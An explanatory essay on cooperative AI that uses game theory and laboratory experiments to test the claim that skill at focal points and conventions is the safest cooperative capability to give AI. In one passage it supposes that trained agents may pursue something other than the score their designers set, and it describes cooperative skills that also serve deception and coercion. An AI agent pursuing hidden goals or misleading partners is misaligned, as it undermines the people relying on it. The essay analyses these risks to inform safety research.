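# Is skill at coordination and conventions the safest cooperative capability to give AI?

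## Coordination games, conventions and the claim about coordination skill

Coordination skill is the ability to match choices with a partner by finding, learning or following a focal point or a convention. The usual example is a problem that the economist Thomas Schelling posed in the 1950s. Two strangers have to meet in New York City on a given day, but they cannot contact each other and nobody has told them where or when. Each must decide where to go and at what time. In Schelling's informal survey, many of his students chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association's *Testing one of the Nobel laureate's biggest ideas*.

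Grand Central was no better a place to meet than a library or a hotel lobby. Schelling explained why people chose it in a 2005 interview with Region Focus, a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. He was teaching at Yale at the time, and many recipients of his questionnaire were students. New England's colleges were then largely single-sex, so couples usually had to travel for a date and needed somewhere to meet. The station stood out to these respondents because of how they lived, and a different group might well have converged on a different place or on none.

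Game theory describes such a situation by listing the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In symbols, s* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy s_i, u_i(s_i*, s_-i*) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_-i*), where u_i is player i's payoff and s_-i* is the other players' strategies. Myerson notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Schelling analysed many of the games in his 1960 book by finding their Nash equilibria. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) define one outcome as *Pareto-dominating* another if it leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. An outcome that no other outcome dominates is *Pareto-optimal*, or Pareto-efficient.

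Suppose that Ann and Ben have only two meeting places to choose from. In each cell the payoff to Ann comes first.

| Pure coordination | Ben: Grand Central | Ben: post office |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Grand Central** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: post office** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both ways of meeting are Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria, so Ann can't use either concept to decide where to go. It is also an equilibrium for each of them to toss a fair coin, but a poor one, because they then miss each other half the time. The difficulty grows with the number of options. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

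Players can coordinate on what Schelling called a *focal point*, an option they choose because it stands out and each expects the other to see that it does. Aharon and colleagues formalise this by giving every equilibrium e a non-negative salience score S(e) and calling the equilibrium with the highest score focal. The formula does not specify where the scores come from. Two players share a unique focal point only under strong assumptions, for example that the same scores apply to both, or that they break ties by the same rule. Researchers have catalogued some of the cues people use, such as whether an option is the only one of its kind, lies in the centre or lies at an extreme, but the salience function for a given group is unknown until someone runs an experiment.

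A focal point can help two people who meet only once, while a *convention* is a regular way of solving a recurring coordination problem that each person follows because the others do. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account in *Convention* (1969), building on Schelling's games. For Lewis, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if, whenever the problem comes up, everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that each member knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. There must also be another regularity that the group could have followed for the same reasons, which is why conventions look arbitrary. Driving on the right is the standard example. Schelling's students may have relied on both a focal point and a convention, since the station stood out to strangers partly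 because couples already met there regularly.

### Common interest, mixed motives and conflict

What a partner can do with a player's willingness to coordinate depends on how much their interests overlap. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by this overlap. In games of pure common interest, whenever one player's payoff rises, everyone else's does too. In games of pure conflict, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Mixed-motive games fill the broad middle between these extremes, where interests partly agree and partly conflict.

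The argument about coordination skill rests on a slightly stricter condition than the one Dafoe and colleagues use. A *common-interest game*, in the strict sense, gives all players identical payoffs in every outcome. A *pure coordination game* is a common-interest game with several equally good ways to match, so the only problem is to pick the same one. The stag hunt, as Dafoe and colleagues describe it, is not a common-interest game in this sense. Two hunters each get 1 if both hunt the stag and 0 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter loses 1.2 and the other gets 0. The hunters agree on the best outcome, but their payoffs differ when they fail to match.

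Many ordinary coordination problems have a conflict built into them. Let Ann live near Grand Central and Ben near the post office, and the game becomes a *battle of the sexes*, in which both players want to match but each prefers a different match:

| Battle of the sexes | Ben: Grand Central | Ben: post office |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Grand Central** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: post office** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

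Both meetings are still Nash equilibria and Pareto-optimal, but a rule for choosing between them now favours one of the players. In the preface to a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalled a scholar who had known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but had thought them separable until he read the book. The second table shows that they are not separable, because Ann cannot press for her preferred meeting without risking that the two don't meet at all.

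This is the smallest example of a *bargaining problem*, a game with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently. Mukobi and colleagues also include in the definition the risk that players who fail to agree will end up with an outcome worse for all of them. In their example, set on a simplified board for the strategy game Diplomacy, two players border the same unclaimed province. Peace is an equilibrium whichever player takes the province, but each would rather take it themselves.

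Writers differ on whether the solution to a battle of the sexes counts as a convention. Dafoe and colleagues reserve the word for games of common interest, and use *norms* for patterns that social rewards and sanctions hold in place among players with mixed motives. Lewis's conditions are broader. If everyone in town meets at Grand Central, that counts as a convention even though Ben would have liked a different custom, because he still prefers to go there as long as Ann does. Lewis's usage suits the question better because it includes conventions that are stable and useful to everyone who follows them, but benefit some people more than others.

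Experimenters need a way to measure how well a group coordinates. The *coordination index*, which Aharon and colleagues take from experiments by Bardsley and colleagues (2010), is the probability that two people drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If m_j of n people chose option j, then

$$CI = \sum_{j} \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

with the sum running over the options. Suppose ten people choose among four meeting places and split 7, 2, 1 and 0. The sum of m_j(m_j − 1) is 42 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 44, and dividing by 10 × 9 gives an index of about 0.49. Multiplying by the number of options gives the *normalised index*, here about 1.96. People who chose at random would average 1 on the normalised index however many options they had, so 1.96 means that this group matched about twice as often as chance.

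The index measures only agreement. If everyone in a town goes to Grand Central, the index is 1 whether they are playing the first game or the second. A high value is therefore evidence of coordination skill, but it doesn't show who benefits from that skill.

### Why researchers rank cooperative capabilities

Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that studies how to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. Mukobi and colleagues describe *cooperative capabilities* as skills that let agents better achieve the goals they share with others. Dafoe and colleagues group them under understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. Several of these skills are just as useful to an agent that wants to take something from its partner.

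Understanding others is the clearest example of a cooperative capability that can also be used to do harm. An agent that can work out what others believe and want is better at finding arrangements that suit everyone, but also at finding others' weaknesses and telling which lies they will believe. Dafoe and colleagues observe that learning to communicate when motives are mixed means learning to send messages that others take to be honest, and a deceiver needs the same ability.

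The ability to commit can likewise help or harm others, because it makes both promises and threats credible. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. When one driver credibly commits to going straight, the other's best reply is to swerve. This prevents the crash, but the driver who swerves gets half a point less than if both had swerved.

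The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, responds to this problem by calling for *differential progress*, which means advancing capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments faster than *dual-use* capabilities, which also serve deception, manipulation or the disempowering of others. In *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, a seminar for the foundation, Clifton and Martin (2022) argued for this priority. They also presented early work on defining and measuring cooperative intelligence, reasoning that nobody can tell whether progress is differential without such a measure.

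The same thinking can guide the choice of a test or training environment. Standard Diplomacy has one winner, so a skilled player puts much effort into deceiving and betraying the others. Mukobi and colleagues designed a variant with no single winner, in which players earn points each year for every supply centre they hold beyond their number of military units. All players can do well by disarming together. The designers wanted skilled play to depend more on capabilities that help everyone cooperate than on those that undermine cooperation.

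The ranking may not matter much if, as Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize, large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to be good on balance. They reason that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel when everybody makes them, much as two chess players who both train end up about level, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They concede that the argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another, and that it depends on the social setting. It also depends on the gains being shared. If one company's agents learn to read and pressure their counterparts a year before anyone else's do, their gains in coercive skill are not offset during that year.

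Another objection is that the dangerous skills will be developed whatever this small field does. The introductory essay *Cooperative AI* grants that the skills needed for cooperation are the same ones needed for deception, manipulation and extortion, and adds that work outside the field is already developing them. It concludes that the field should study these skills as they emerge and try to steer their development. That strengthens the case for ranking cooperative skills, since a small field must choose where to put its effort.

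Dafoe and colleagues ask which capabilities lean towards cooperation and tentatively suggest several. One is *cheap talk*, communication that binds nobody and does not directly affect payoffs, because an agent can ignore a channel that does it no good. Another is the multilateral commitment, such as a legal contract, which takes effect only when all the parties consent, whereas a single party can issue a threat. They also mention trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations. Their examples do not include skill at finding focal points and conventions.

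### The claim in premises

The case for adding it to the list, and for putting it at the top, runs as follows.

1. In a common-interest game all players receive identical payoffs in every outcome, so there is nothing for one player to take from another.
2. Exploitation is a partner's gaining at one's expense by making use of one's skill or flexibility.
3. Coordination skill is skill at playing common-interest games, above all pure coordination games.
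4. Coordination skill therefore has no exploitative use.
5. Understanding others and making commitments do have exploitative uses, so coordination skill is the least disputed candidate for differential progress.

This ranking is an inference from the foundation's criterion. Clifton and Martin name understanding and commitment as skills that can do harm, and they name no skill that is free of the problem in the summary of their seminar. The phrase "least disputed" is weak evidence that coordination skill is safe, because few people have disputed its safety in a debate that has mostly been about other skills.

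The argument is attractive because it does not rely on an agent's goodwill. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes capabilities, meaning what a system can do, from propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Most reassurance about a dual-use capability has to come from propensities. For example, an agent that understands people well is safe to deal with if it is disposed to treat them well. But where payoffs are identical, even an agent with no goodwill does best for itself by doing what is best for its partner. This protects both the skilled agent and its partner, and the proof takes only a few lines.

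Cheap talk and contracts protect people by letting them refuse, since a listener can stop listening and a party can decline to sign. Coordination skill protects people only through the payoffs, so the protection changes when the payoffs change. In the second table, Ben can refuse to follow a custom of meeting at Grand Central, but if Ann goes there anyway, he gets 0 instead of 1.

Premise 3 is therefore the most vulnerable part of the argument, because the skill is not confined to the games that define it. An agent that has learned to spot what stands out, or to pick up a local custom quickly, can use that ability as readily in a battle of the sexes as in a pure coordination game. The premises also cover only the players, not the people whom a well-coordinated group might exclude or collude against.

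How often the strict condition holds depends partly on which cases one considers. Dafoe and colleagues cite a taxonomy of 144 games with two players and two strategies each, the great majority of which contain some common interest. Complete common interest is much rarer. The most important instance they discuss is a person and an AI assistant whose preferences match that person's, and they call even this an edge case among cooperation problems. When two such assistants act for two different people, there are again two sets of interests.

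Coordination skill may also not be a separate capability. Dafoe and colleagues list knowledge of local driving conventions under understanding, next to the ability to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. To choose Grand Central, a Yale student had to judge what another person would find obvious, and an agent that becomes very good at such judgments has become better at modelling people in general. Some coordination doesn't require people to reason about each other's minds. A sports team can learn through long practice to move as a unit, and drivers in many places settled on a side of the road before any law required it. If coordination skill is to be safer than understanding, the habits of the team and the drivers are a better model for it than the student's reasoning.

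## Theory: why a partner cannot exploit coordination skill when payoffs are identical

Let u(s) be the payoff that Ann and Ben both receive in outcome s of a common-interest game. However the two of them behave, and even if they choose at random, their behaviour gives each outcome some probability p(s). Each of them can then expect to receive

$$U(p)=\sum_{s}p(s)\,u(s)$$

Suppose that Ann, Ben or both change strategy, so that the probabilities become p′(s). Ann's expected payoff changes by Σ(p′(s) − p(s))u(s), and Ben's changes by the same amount. Ben therefore cannot exploit Ann by any change of strategy, because exploitation would require him to gain while she loses. The same proof works for any number of players.

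If the change makes Ann better off, it makes Ben better off too, whether she lied to him, threatened him or worked out how he thinks. Ben can't use a refusal as leverage either, because if he stays away from Grand Central, the payoff falls from 1 to 0 for both of them. He also has nothing to demand, because no outcome gives him more than it gives Ann.

Once Ann has decided where to go, she also does best by telling Ben the truth. His best reply is the choice that maximizes u given her decision, which is also the choice she wants him to make.

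Ann and Ben need not measure their payoffs in the same units. If Ben's payoff is always twice Ann's plus 5, they still gain and lose together. But ranking the outcomes in the same order, which is all that Dafoe and colleagues require for pure common interest, doesn't guarantee this. If three outcomes pay Ann and Ben (10, 10), (9, 2) and (0, 0), both rank them in that order. Yet if a change of strategy replaces an even chance of the best and worst outcomes with the certainty of the middle one, Ann's expected payoff rises from 5 to 9 while Ben's falls from 5 to 2.

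### An example with ten options

Suppose that Ann and Ben must each pick one of ten meeting places, and that each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If Ann picks place j with probability p_j and Ben picks it with probability q_j, they match with probability

$$M=\sum_{j=1}^{10}p_j q_j$$

If Ann and Ben each guess uniformly among ten places, they match with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10. If one place stands out, and each of them picks it with probability 0.6 and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other nine, they match at the salient place with probability 0.36 and somewhere else with probability 9 × (0.4/9)², or about 0.02, for a total of about 0.38. If Ann then learns to pick the salient place every time, the rate rises to 0.60. Ben's payoff rises by as much as Ann's, even though he has learned nothing.

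| Probability of a match | Ben guesses uniformly | Ben picks the salient place with probability 0.6 | Ben always picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann guesses uniformly** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Ann picks the salient place with probability 0.6** | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| **Ann always picks it** | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The first column of figures is constant because, against a uniform guesser, M is 0.1 × Σp_j, which is 0.10 whatever Ann does. More generally, her best possible rate is the largest of Ben's q_j. Her skill is knowing which place that is, and its value depends on how predictable Ben is.

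Coordination skill can be worse than guessing when partners have different conventions. If Ben comes from a town where a different place stands out, and he picks that one with probability 0.6, Ann's confident choice matches his only about 4% of the time. Trained agents can fail similarly with unfamiliar partners. But Ben bears the same loss as Ann, so he has no reason to cause it deliberately.

### Skill and the disposition to use it

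Always going to the salient place helps Ann when Ben wants to meet her, but it isn't safe in itself. If Ben owed her money and wanted to avoid her, he could predict where she would be and escape every time, whereas she would catch him one time in ten if she picked a place uniformly at random.

Coordination skill is the ability to predict a partner's likely choice. Ben could use it to avoid Ann as well as to meet her. In a common-interest game, self-interest gives players a reason to use the skill cooperatively, but only if the payoffs in the table match what they actually pursue. If Ben enjoys making Ann wait, his real payoffs differ from hers even though the table shows them as equal.

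This matters for machines because a designer can give two agents the same score in every outcome, but the agents may have learned to pursue something other than the score. Dafoe and colleagues take agents' fundamental preferences as given and leave the task of giving a machine the preferences its user intends to alignment research. The safety proof has to take preferences as given too. People's preferences can also conflict less than their payoffs in the table do. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) notes that people in a prisoner's dilemma with moderate stakes often act as if cooperating together were worth something extra to them. In the standard game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but the extra value turns it into a coordination game.

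An agent might follow a convention because it has checked that doing so serves its user, or it might follow any convention it detects, out of habit. The two kinds of agent behave identically in every common-interest game, so tests that use only such games cannot distinguish them.

### The stag hunt and Aumann's argument

The stag hunt shows how little has to change for the protection to fail. Let the payoffs be as follows.

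| Stag hunt | Ben: stag | Ben: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann: hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The review *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021) defines a common interest game as one with an outcome that all players strictly prefer to every other, and treats this as equivalent to perfectly aligned interests. The stag hunt meets that definition because both players most prefer hunting the stag together, but their interests are not perfectly aligned, and one player can exploit the other. Suppose Ann has decided to hunt hare. She gets 2 if Ben also hunts hare and 3 if he hunts stag. If she persuades him to hunt stag, she gains 1 and he loses 2.

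Ann may have good reason to choose hare. If she thinks Ben will hunt stag with probability p, her expected payoff is 4p from stag and 3p + 2(1 − p) from hare, so stag is better only if p is above 2/3. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium *risk-dominant*, roughly meaning that hare is the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

In 1990 the mathematician Robert Aumann used a game of this kind to argue that talk cannot help the hunters. In his version, each gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, he gets 8 and the other gets 0. Each hunter always gets more if the other hunts the stag, so each will promise to hunt it whether or not he means to. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) reports Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt the stag therefore carries no information about what either hunter will do.

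Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of a message. A statement of intent is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Ann's statement "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if Ben hunts stag, she does best to hunt it too, but it is not self-signalling, because she would like him to believe it even if she is hunting hares.

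They accept the logic but suspect that talk would still do much to help the hunters coordinate. Charness gives a reason. If Ann expects Ben to believe her, she does best by telling the truth and hunting stag, because she gets 4 instead of 3, so her promise is credible. The outcome depends on whether the players start out expecting belief or disbelief, and both expectations are consistent. Joseph Farrell had also suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if Ann decides what to hunt before choosing her words, but much less clear if she speaks first. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had given priority to the equilibrium with higher payoffs for everyone, but Aumann's argument persuaded Harsanyi to select equilibria by risk dominance alone.

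Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the argument on volunteers at the University of Manchester. They compared two games in which players earned 1,000 points each if both chose Red, and a player who chose Red alone earned nothing. In one game, Blue earned 800 whatever the partner did, so a player who intended to choose Blue gained nothing by misleading the partner. In the other, Blue earned 700 if the partner also chose it and 900 if the partner chose Red, which reproduces the temptation in Aumann's example. Before choosing, both players announced their intentions at the same time, but the announcements were not binding.

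When both players had announced Red, both chose it in 137 of 148 cases in the game without the temptation, but in only 32 of 130 cases in the game with it. The choices Clark and colleagues report imply that in 65 of those 130 cases, one player kept the agreement and got nothing while the other broke it and got 900. They estimate that a player earned the most points by always announcing Red and then choosing Blue.

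Charness got a very different result in Barcelona. One randomly chosen player in each pair sent a written message, and the pairs reached the efficient outcome 86% of the time, against 16% without messages. When senders had to fix their action before writing, the rate was only 38%, as Farrell's point about timing would suggest. Charness also ran the tempting Manchester payoffs with one-way messages, and 84% of pairs reached the efficient outcome. The payoffs alone therefore can't explain why so many agreements broke down in Manchester. There, both players sent messages at the same time, they used computers, and they came from a different population.

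Later work suggests that the number of speakers is part of the explanation. In an online stag hunt reported in *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024), pairs reached the efficient outcome 20% of the time without messages, 90% with one speaker and 51% with two. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (Hallers-Haalboom, De Jaegher and colleagues, 2025) also reports a benefit from communication in the stag hunt.

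Aumann's argument that talk will have no effect has predicted behavior poorly. But his observation that a player can gain by lying matters for the safety of coordination skill, and the Manchester results show that many people act on that incentive. An agent that can reliably persuade others to join a stag hunt can also use that skill to leave them hunting the stag alone.

Identical payoffs are enough to prevent such lies, but they aren't necessary. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and can choose among three good restaurants and a poor diner at the station. Whoever ends up alone at the diner gets −2 while the other gets 0, so their payoffs are not identical. But if Susan says she is going to a particular good restaurant, Roberto can believe her, because she has nothing to gain by sending him to the wrong place. A practical test is whether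 a player, having decided what to do, would want the partner to know it. More situations pass this test than have identical payoffs, but it protects only against deception, not against an unequal division of the gains.

### When a player wrongly believes that interests coincide

The proof is about the players' actual payoffs, and a player may be mistaken about them. Another pair of examples from Farrell and Rabin shows how easily this can happen. A firm wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low, but only she knows her ability. The firm gets 1 if it correctly gives her the demanding job, 3 if it correctly gives her the undemanding one, and 0 if it gives her the wrong job.

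In one version of the example, Sally would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her, so she tells the truth. The firm believes her and, if high and low ability are equally likely, gets 2 on average. In the other version, Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, so she always claims high ability. If the firm still believes her, it gets 1 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 0.5. It would get 1.5 on average if it ignored her and always gave her the undemanding job.

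The firm's payoffs are the same in both versions. The versions differ only in what Sally would get from the demanding job if her ability were low, and the firm can't discover this without understanding her interests as well as its own. An agent that wants to rely on the safety of common-interest games therefore needs some ability to work out what others want, which is the capability that the argument for coordination skill was meant to avoid.

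Assuming common interest by default is also risky. According to the scientific background to Schelling and Aumann's 2005 Nobel Prize, Schelling stressed that almost all decisions involving several people mix common and conflicting interests. An agent trained only on common-interest games has no chance to learn this. Dafoe and colleagues point out that some problems, including trust and commitment, arise only when motives are mixed.

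People do notice when interests conflict, at least when the conflict is plain. Charness had some of his subjects play a prisoner's dilemma in which they could send the same kind of written message. A player who cooperated against a defector got 10, while the defector got 120. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time, but only about one in ten of them then cooperated, and a slightly smaller share of the receivers cooperated in response. Students from the same population had trusted almost every such message in the stag hunt. The receivers protected themselves by recognising which game they were in, an ability that skill at matching would not have given them.

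### Lock-in to an inferior convention

Even when payoffs are identical and both players know it, they can coordinate on a choice that is bad for both. In Farrell and Rabin's dinner example, the good restaurants are worth 3 to each colleague and the station diner only 1, but the diner may be what stands out to people who grew up in the town. Farrell and Rabin argue that focal points are seldom the best available choice, because they predate the problem and nobody has adapted them to it.

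In a simpler version of the game, there is only one good restaurant and missing each other always gives both of them 0. If Roberto is at the diner, Susan gets 1 by going there and 0 by going to the restaurant, so neither of them can do better by switching alone. She should try the restaurant only if she thinks the probability p that Roberto will go there is above 1/4, because 3p exceeds 1 − p only then. If she instead met a different person from the town each evening, switching would benefit her only after more than a quarter of the town had switched.

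This is a general feature of common-interest games. *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2020) classes them as potential games, where a single function measures how much any player gains or loses when only that player changes action. In a common-interest game, that function is the shared payoff u. Players who improve their choices one at a time therefore raise u at each step, but they stop once no single change can raise it further. The diner is one such stopping point. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) confirms that the best outcome for all is always a Nash equilibrium, but the players may never reach it.

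When partners settle on an inferior convention, neither exploits the other, because both lose equally. But such conventions weaken the claim that coordination skill is the safest capability to develop, since an agent that is good at finding and learning conventions can help entrench a bad one. Dafoe and colleagues warn against unintentionally locking in inferior equilibria as AI systems spread through society, and give this as a reason to do research on cooperation early.

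The obvious remedy is to talk. When payoffs are identical, Roberto has every reason to believe the message "let's go to the restaurant." Farrell and Rabin conclude that talk works better than focal points in pure coordination problems, and that small groups can usually talk.

But credible talk doesn't guarantee the better outcome. Clark and colleagues ran a third game in which matching on Red paid 1,000 each and matching on Blue paid 900. Players who intended to choose Blue wanted their partners to choose Blue too, so nobody had an incentive to lie. Players kept their agreements in most cases, but only about half of the announcements were for Red, and many pairs used their messages to agree on Blue. The researchers suspect that the gap between 900 and 1,000 was too small to be worth the risk, because a player who chose Red alone got nothing. They calculate from the observed choices that announcing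 Blue was the better policy as long as matching on Blue paid more than about 850.

Players can even match more often and earn less. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2010) analyse inexperienced players who reason only a few steps ahead about each other. They find that in symmetric two-player, two-action games, one-way messages never reduce coordination on Nash equilibria but sometimes reduce average payoffs.

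### Unequal costs of switching

Leaving a bad convention usually takes time or money, such as time to learn a new system or money for new equipment. Suppose Ann and Ben now get 1 each from their old convention and would get 3 each from a new one, before subtracting 0.5 for Ann's effort and expense in switching and 2.5 for Ben's. If only one of them switches, they fail to match, and the one who switched still bears that effort and expense.

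| Switching | Ben: stay | Ben: switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: stay** | 1, 1 | 0, −2.5 |
| **Ann: switch** | −0.5, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 |

Without the costs, this is a common-interest game in which both players prefer the new convention. With the costs included, Ann gains 1.5 from the change and Ben loses 0.5. Both conventions are still Nash equilibria, so the game is now a battle of the sexes. If Ann switches and can't go back, Ben's best reply is to follow her, because he gets 0.5 instead of 0. He ends up worse off than under the old convention, and Ann can impose the change on him because he is ready to match her.

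Equal losses from switching would be less of a problem. If switching reduced each player's payoff by 0.5, the payoffs would still differ whenever only one switched, so the game would no longer meet the strict definition. But both would prefer the new convention, and neither could gain by luring the other into a mismatch.

Agranov compared a stag hunt in which both players gained from the better equilibrium with a version in which only one player gained, though she did not study switching costs directly. She kept the total payoff in each equilibrium the same across the two games. When only one player gained, pairs reached the efficient outcome 2% of the time without messages, 27% with one speaker and 28% with two, well below the rates when both gained. With about 20 participants in each condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large.

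Participants in Agranov's experiment mostly did what the messages proposed, so disbelief was not the main obstacle. But they proposed the efficient equilibrium less often when only one player stood to gain from it. When both players stood to gain, 92% of the messages from a single speaker proposed it. When only one did, 48% of messages from speakers who would gain nothing proposed it, and 38% from speakers who would gain. Agranov attributes the drop to players taking the inequality into account.

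A side payment can restore a common interest in switching. In the table, if Ann paid Ben more than 0.5 but less than 1.5, both would be better off than under the old convention. They would then have to agree on the amount, over which their interests are directly opposed.

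## Theory: what changes when a convention favours one side

Changing the payoffs in the earlier battle of the sexes game shows how much of the safety argument holds when a convention benefits one side more. Ann still prefers Grand Central, and Ben still prefers the post office.

| Battle of the sexes | Ben: Grand Central | Ben: post office |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Grand Central** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: post office** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

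### What each player gains from a convention

Suppose that Ann and Ben have no convention and neither place stands out. Besides the two equilibria in which they meet for certain, the game has one in which both choose at random. If Ben goes to Grand Central with probability q, Ann expects 3q from going there and 2(1 − q) from going to the post office. She is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which makes q = 0.4. By the same reasoning Ann goes to Grand Central with probability 0.6, so each of them picks their own favourite 60% of the time. They match with probability

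$$0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6=0.48$$

and each can expect 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

This is a natural baseline for two people without coordination skill, because each can guarantee an average of 1.2 whatever the other does. If Ann goes to Grand Central with probability 0.4, she averages 1.2 whether Ben is there (0.4 × 3) or at the post office (0.6 × 2).

A custom of meeting at Grand Central gives Ann 3 and Ben 2. Ann is 1.8 better off than at the baseline, and even Ben, whom the custom disfavours, is 0.8 better off. Both players gain for any payoffs a > b > 0. Random choice gives each player ab/(a + b), so the convention raises the favoured player's payoff by a²/(a + b) and the other's by b²/(a + b). The ratio of these gains is the square of the ratio of the payoffs. The favoured player therefore gains 2.25 times as much as the other when the payoffs are 3 and 2, and 81 times as much when they are 9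 and 1, where the other's payoff rises only from 0.9 to 1.

Ann and Ben could share the advantage by tossing a fair coin that both can see, and meeting at Grand Central on heads and at the post office on tails. Each then expects 2.5. Nobody has to enforce the result, because if the coin comes up heads and Ben expects Ann to go to Grand Central, he does best to go there too. They need to use the same coin, because if each tossed their own, they would match only half the time and average 1.25. People who meet regularly can get the same result as the shared coin by taking turns.

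The custom of Grand Central is worth 0.8 more to Ben than random choice and 0.5 less than the shared coin, so whether it is good for him depends on the comparison. The coin does not remove the conflict altogether. A biased coin that picks Grand Central with probability w gives Ann 2 + w and Ben 3 − w, so they could argue about the bias just as they argued about the place. The fair coin stands out here only because the game treats the two players alike. If Ann got 6 instead of 3 at Grand Central, the fair coin, the coin that equalises their payoffs and the coin that maximises their total would all differ. Agents built to follow different welfare functions (rules that rank outcomes for the group) might then each insist on a different coin.

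### Why a flexible partner rewards stubbornness

A worked illustration shows what happens when the players can choose how willing to be to adapt. Suppose that each chooses one of two dispositions before they meet. A stubborn player always goes to their own favourite place. A flexible player goes wherever a stubborn partner goes, and uses the shared coin with another flexible player. With the payoffs above, the choice of dispositions is itself a game:

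| Dispositions | Ben: flexible | Ben: stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: flexible** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 3 |
| **Ann: stubborn** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, like the one between the two drivers. If Ann knows that Ben is flexible, she gets 3 by being stubborn and only 2.5 by being flexible. Her stubbornness lowers Ben's payoff from 2.5 to 2. This exploits Ben, but only mildly, since 2 is still well above the 1.2 he could secure alone.

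If Ben is stubborn with probability x, Ann expects 3(1 − x) from stubbornness and 2.5(1 − x) + 2x from flexibility. Stubbornness is therefore better for her when x is below 0.2, that is, when she is more than 80% sure that he will adapt. For general payoffs a and b, the threshold is (a − b)/(a + b). With payoffs of 9 and 1 it rises to 0.8, so Ann should hold out even if she thinks the chance that Ben will adapt is only slightly above 20%. The more unequal the payoffs, the smaller the chance of Ben adapting that is enough to justify stubbornness.

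Ben can protect himself by being a little less accommodating. Suppose he offers to use the coin and, if Ann refuses, follows her to Grand Central only with probability y. Ann then expects 3y from refusing, which is less than the 2.5 she expects from the coin if y is below 5/6. So Ben has to refuse to follow her slightly more than one time in six. But he loses 2 each time he refuses, so Ann has reason to doubt that he will do it unless he has bound himself or has a reputation to protect. To be safe in a battle of the sexes, a player with coordination skill therefore also needs some ability to make commitments, a capability the original argument ranked as more dangerous.

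Ben also has to judge what kind of partner Ann is. She may be holding out for a larger payoff, or she may come from a town where everyone meets at Grand Central and nobody has heard of the coin. Her behaviour is the same in both cases. If Ben refuses to follow her in the second case, he punishes someone who wasn't trying to take anything from him, and they don't meet.

### Schelling on tacit bargaining

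Schelling developed his theory of focal points partly to explain how people settle such conflicts without talking. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, recount his example of two army commanders who each want to stop advancing without fighting a battle. A river or a ridge may strike both as the obvious place to stop, even if it leaves one army with less territory or poorer land.

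The commander who does worse with the river as the boundary accepts it because he believes the other commander will stop there and will expect him to do the same, so pressing on would mean a battle. Ben is in the same position when he and Ann both expect to meet at Grand Central. Even if he thinks the custom is unfair, he would miss her by going elsewhere.

Schelling thought that focal points would also constrain people who can talk. Suppose two negotiators have a fixed deadline. Just before it, they have no time for another reply, so they must choose without communicating. If both already know which agreement would stand out at that moment, neither has a reason to accept one that is worse for itself earlier. The argument requires a deadline that both take seriously and a shared view of what stands out. It is also a conjecture about how people reason, and laboratory tests have found that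 even a small conflict of interest can weaken a focal point's influence.

An option may stand out because of its payoffs or because of how the players and options are labelled. Isoni and colleagues count an equal split or the highest total as a payoff-based focal point. In their example of a label, one player is called "King" and the other "Duke", and both may expect the outcome that favours the King. In the battle of the sexes, each meeting place gives Ann and Ben unequal payoffs, and the total is the same at both. Unless they can toss a coin or take turns, they have only labels and history to go by. Both are arbitrary, and one side may be able to arrange them.

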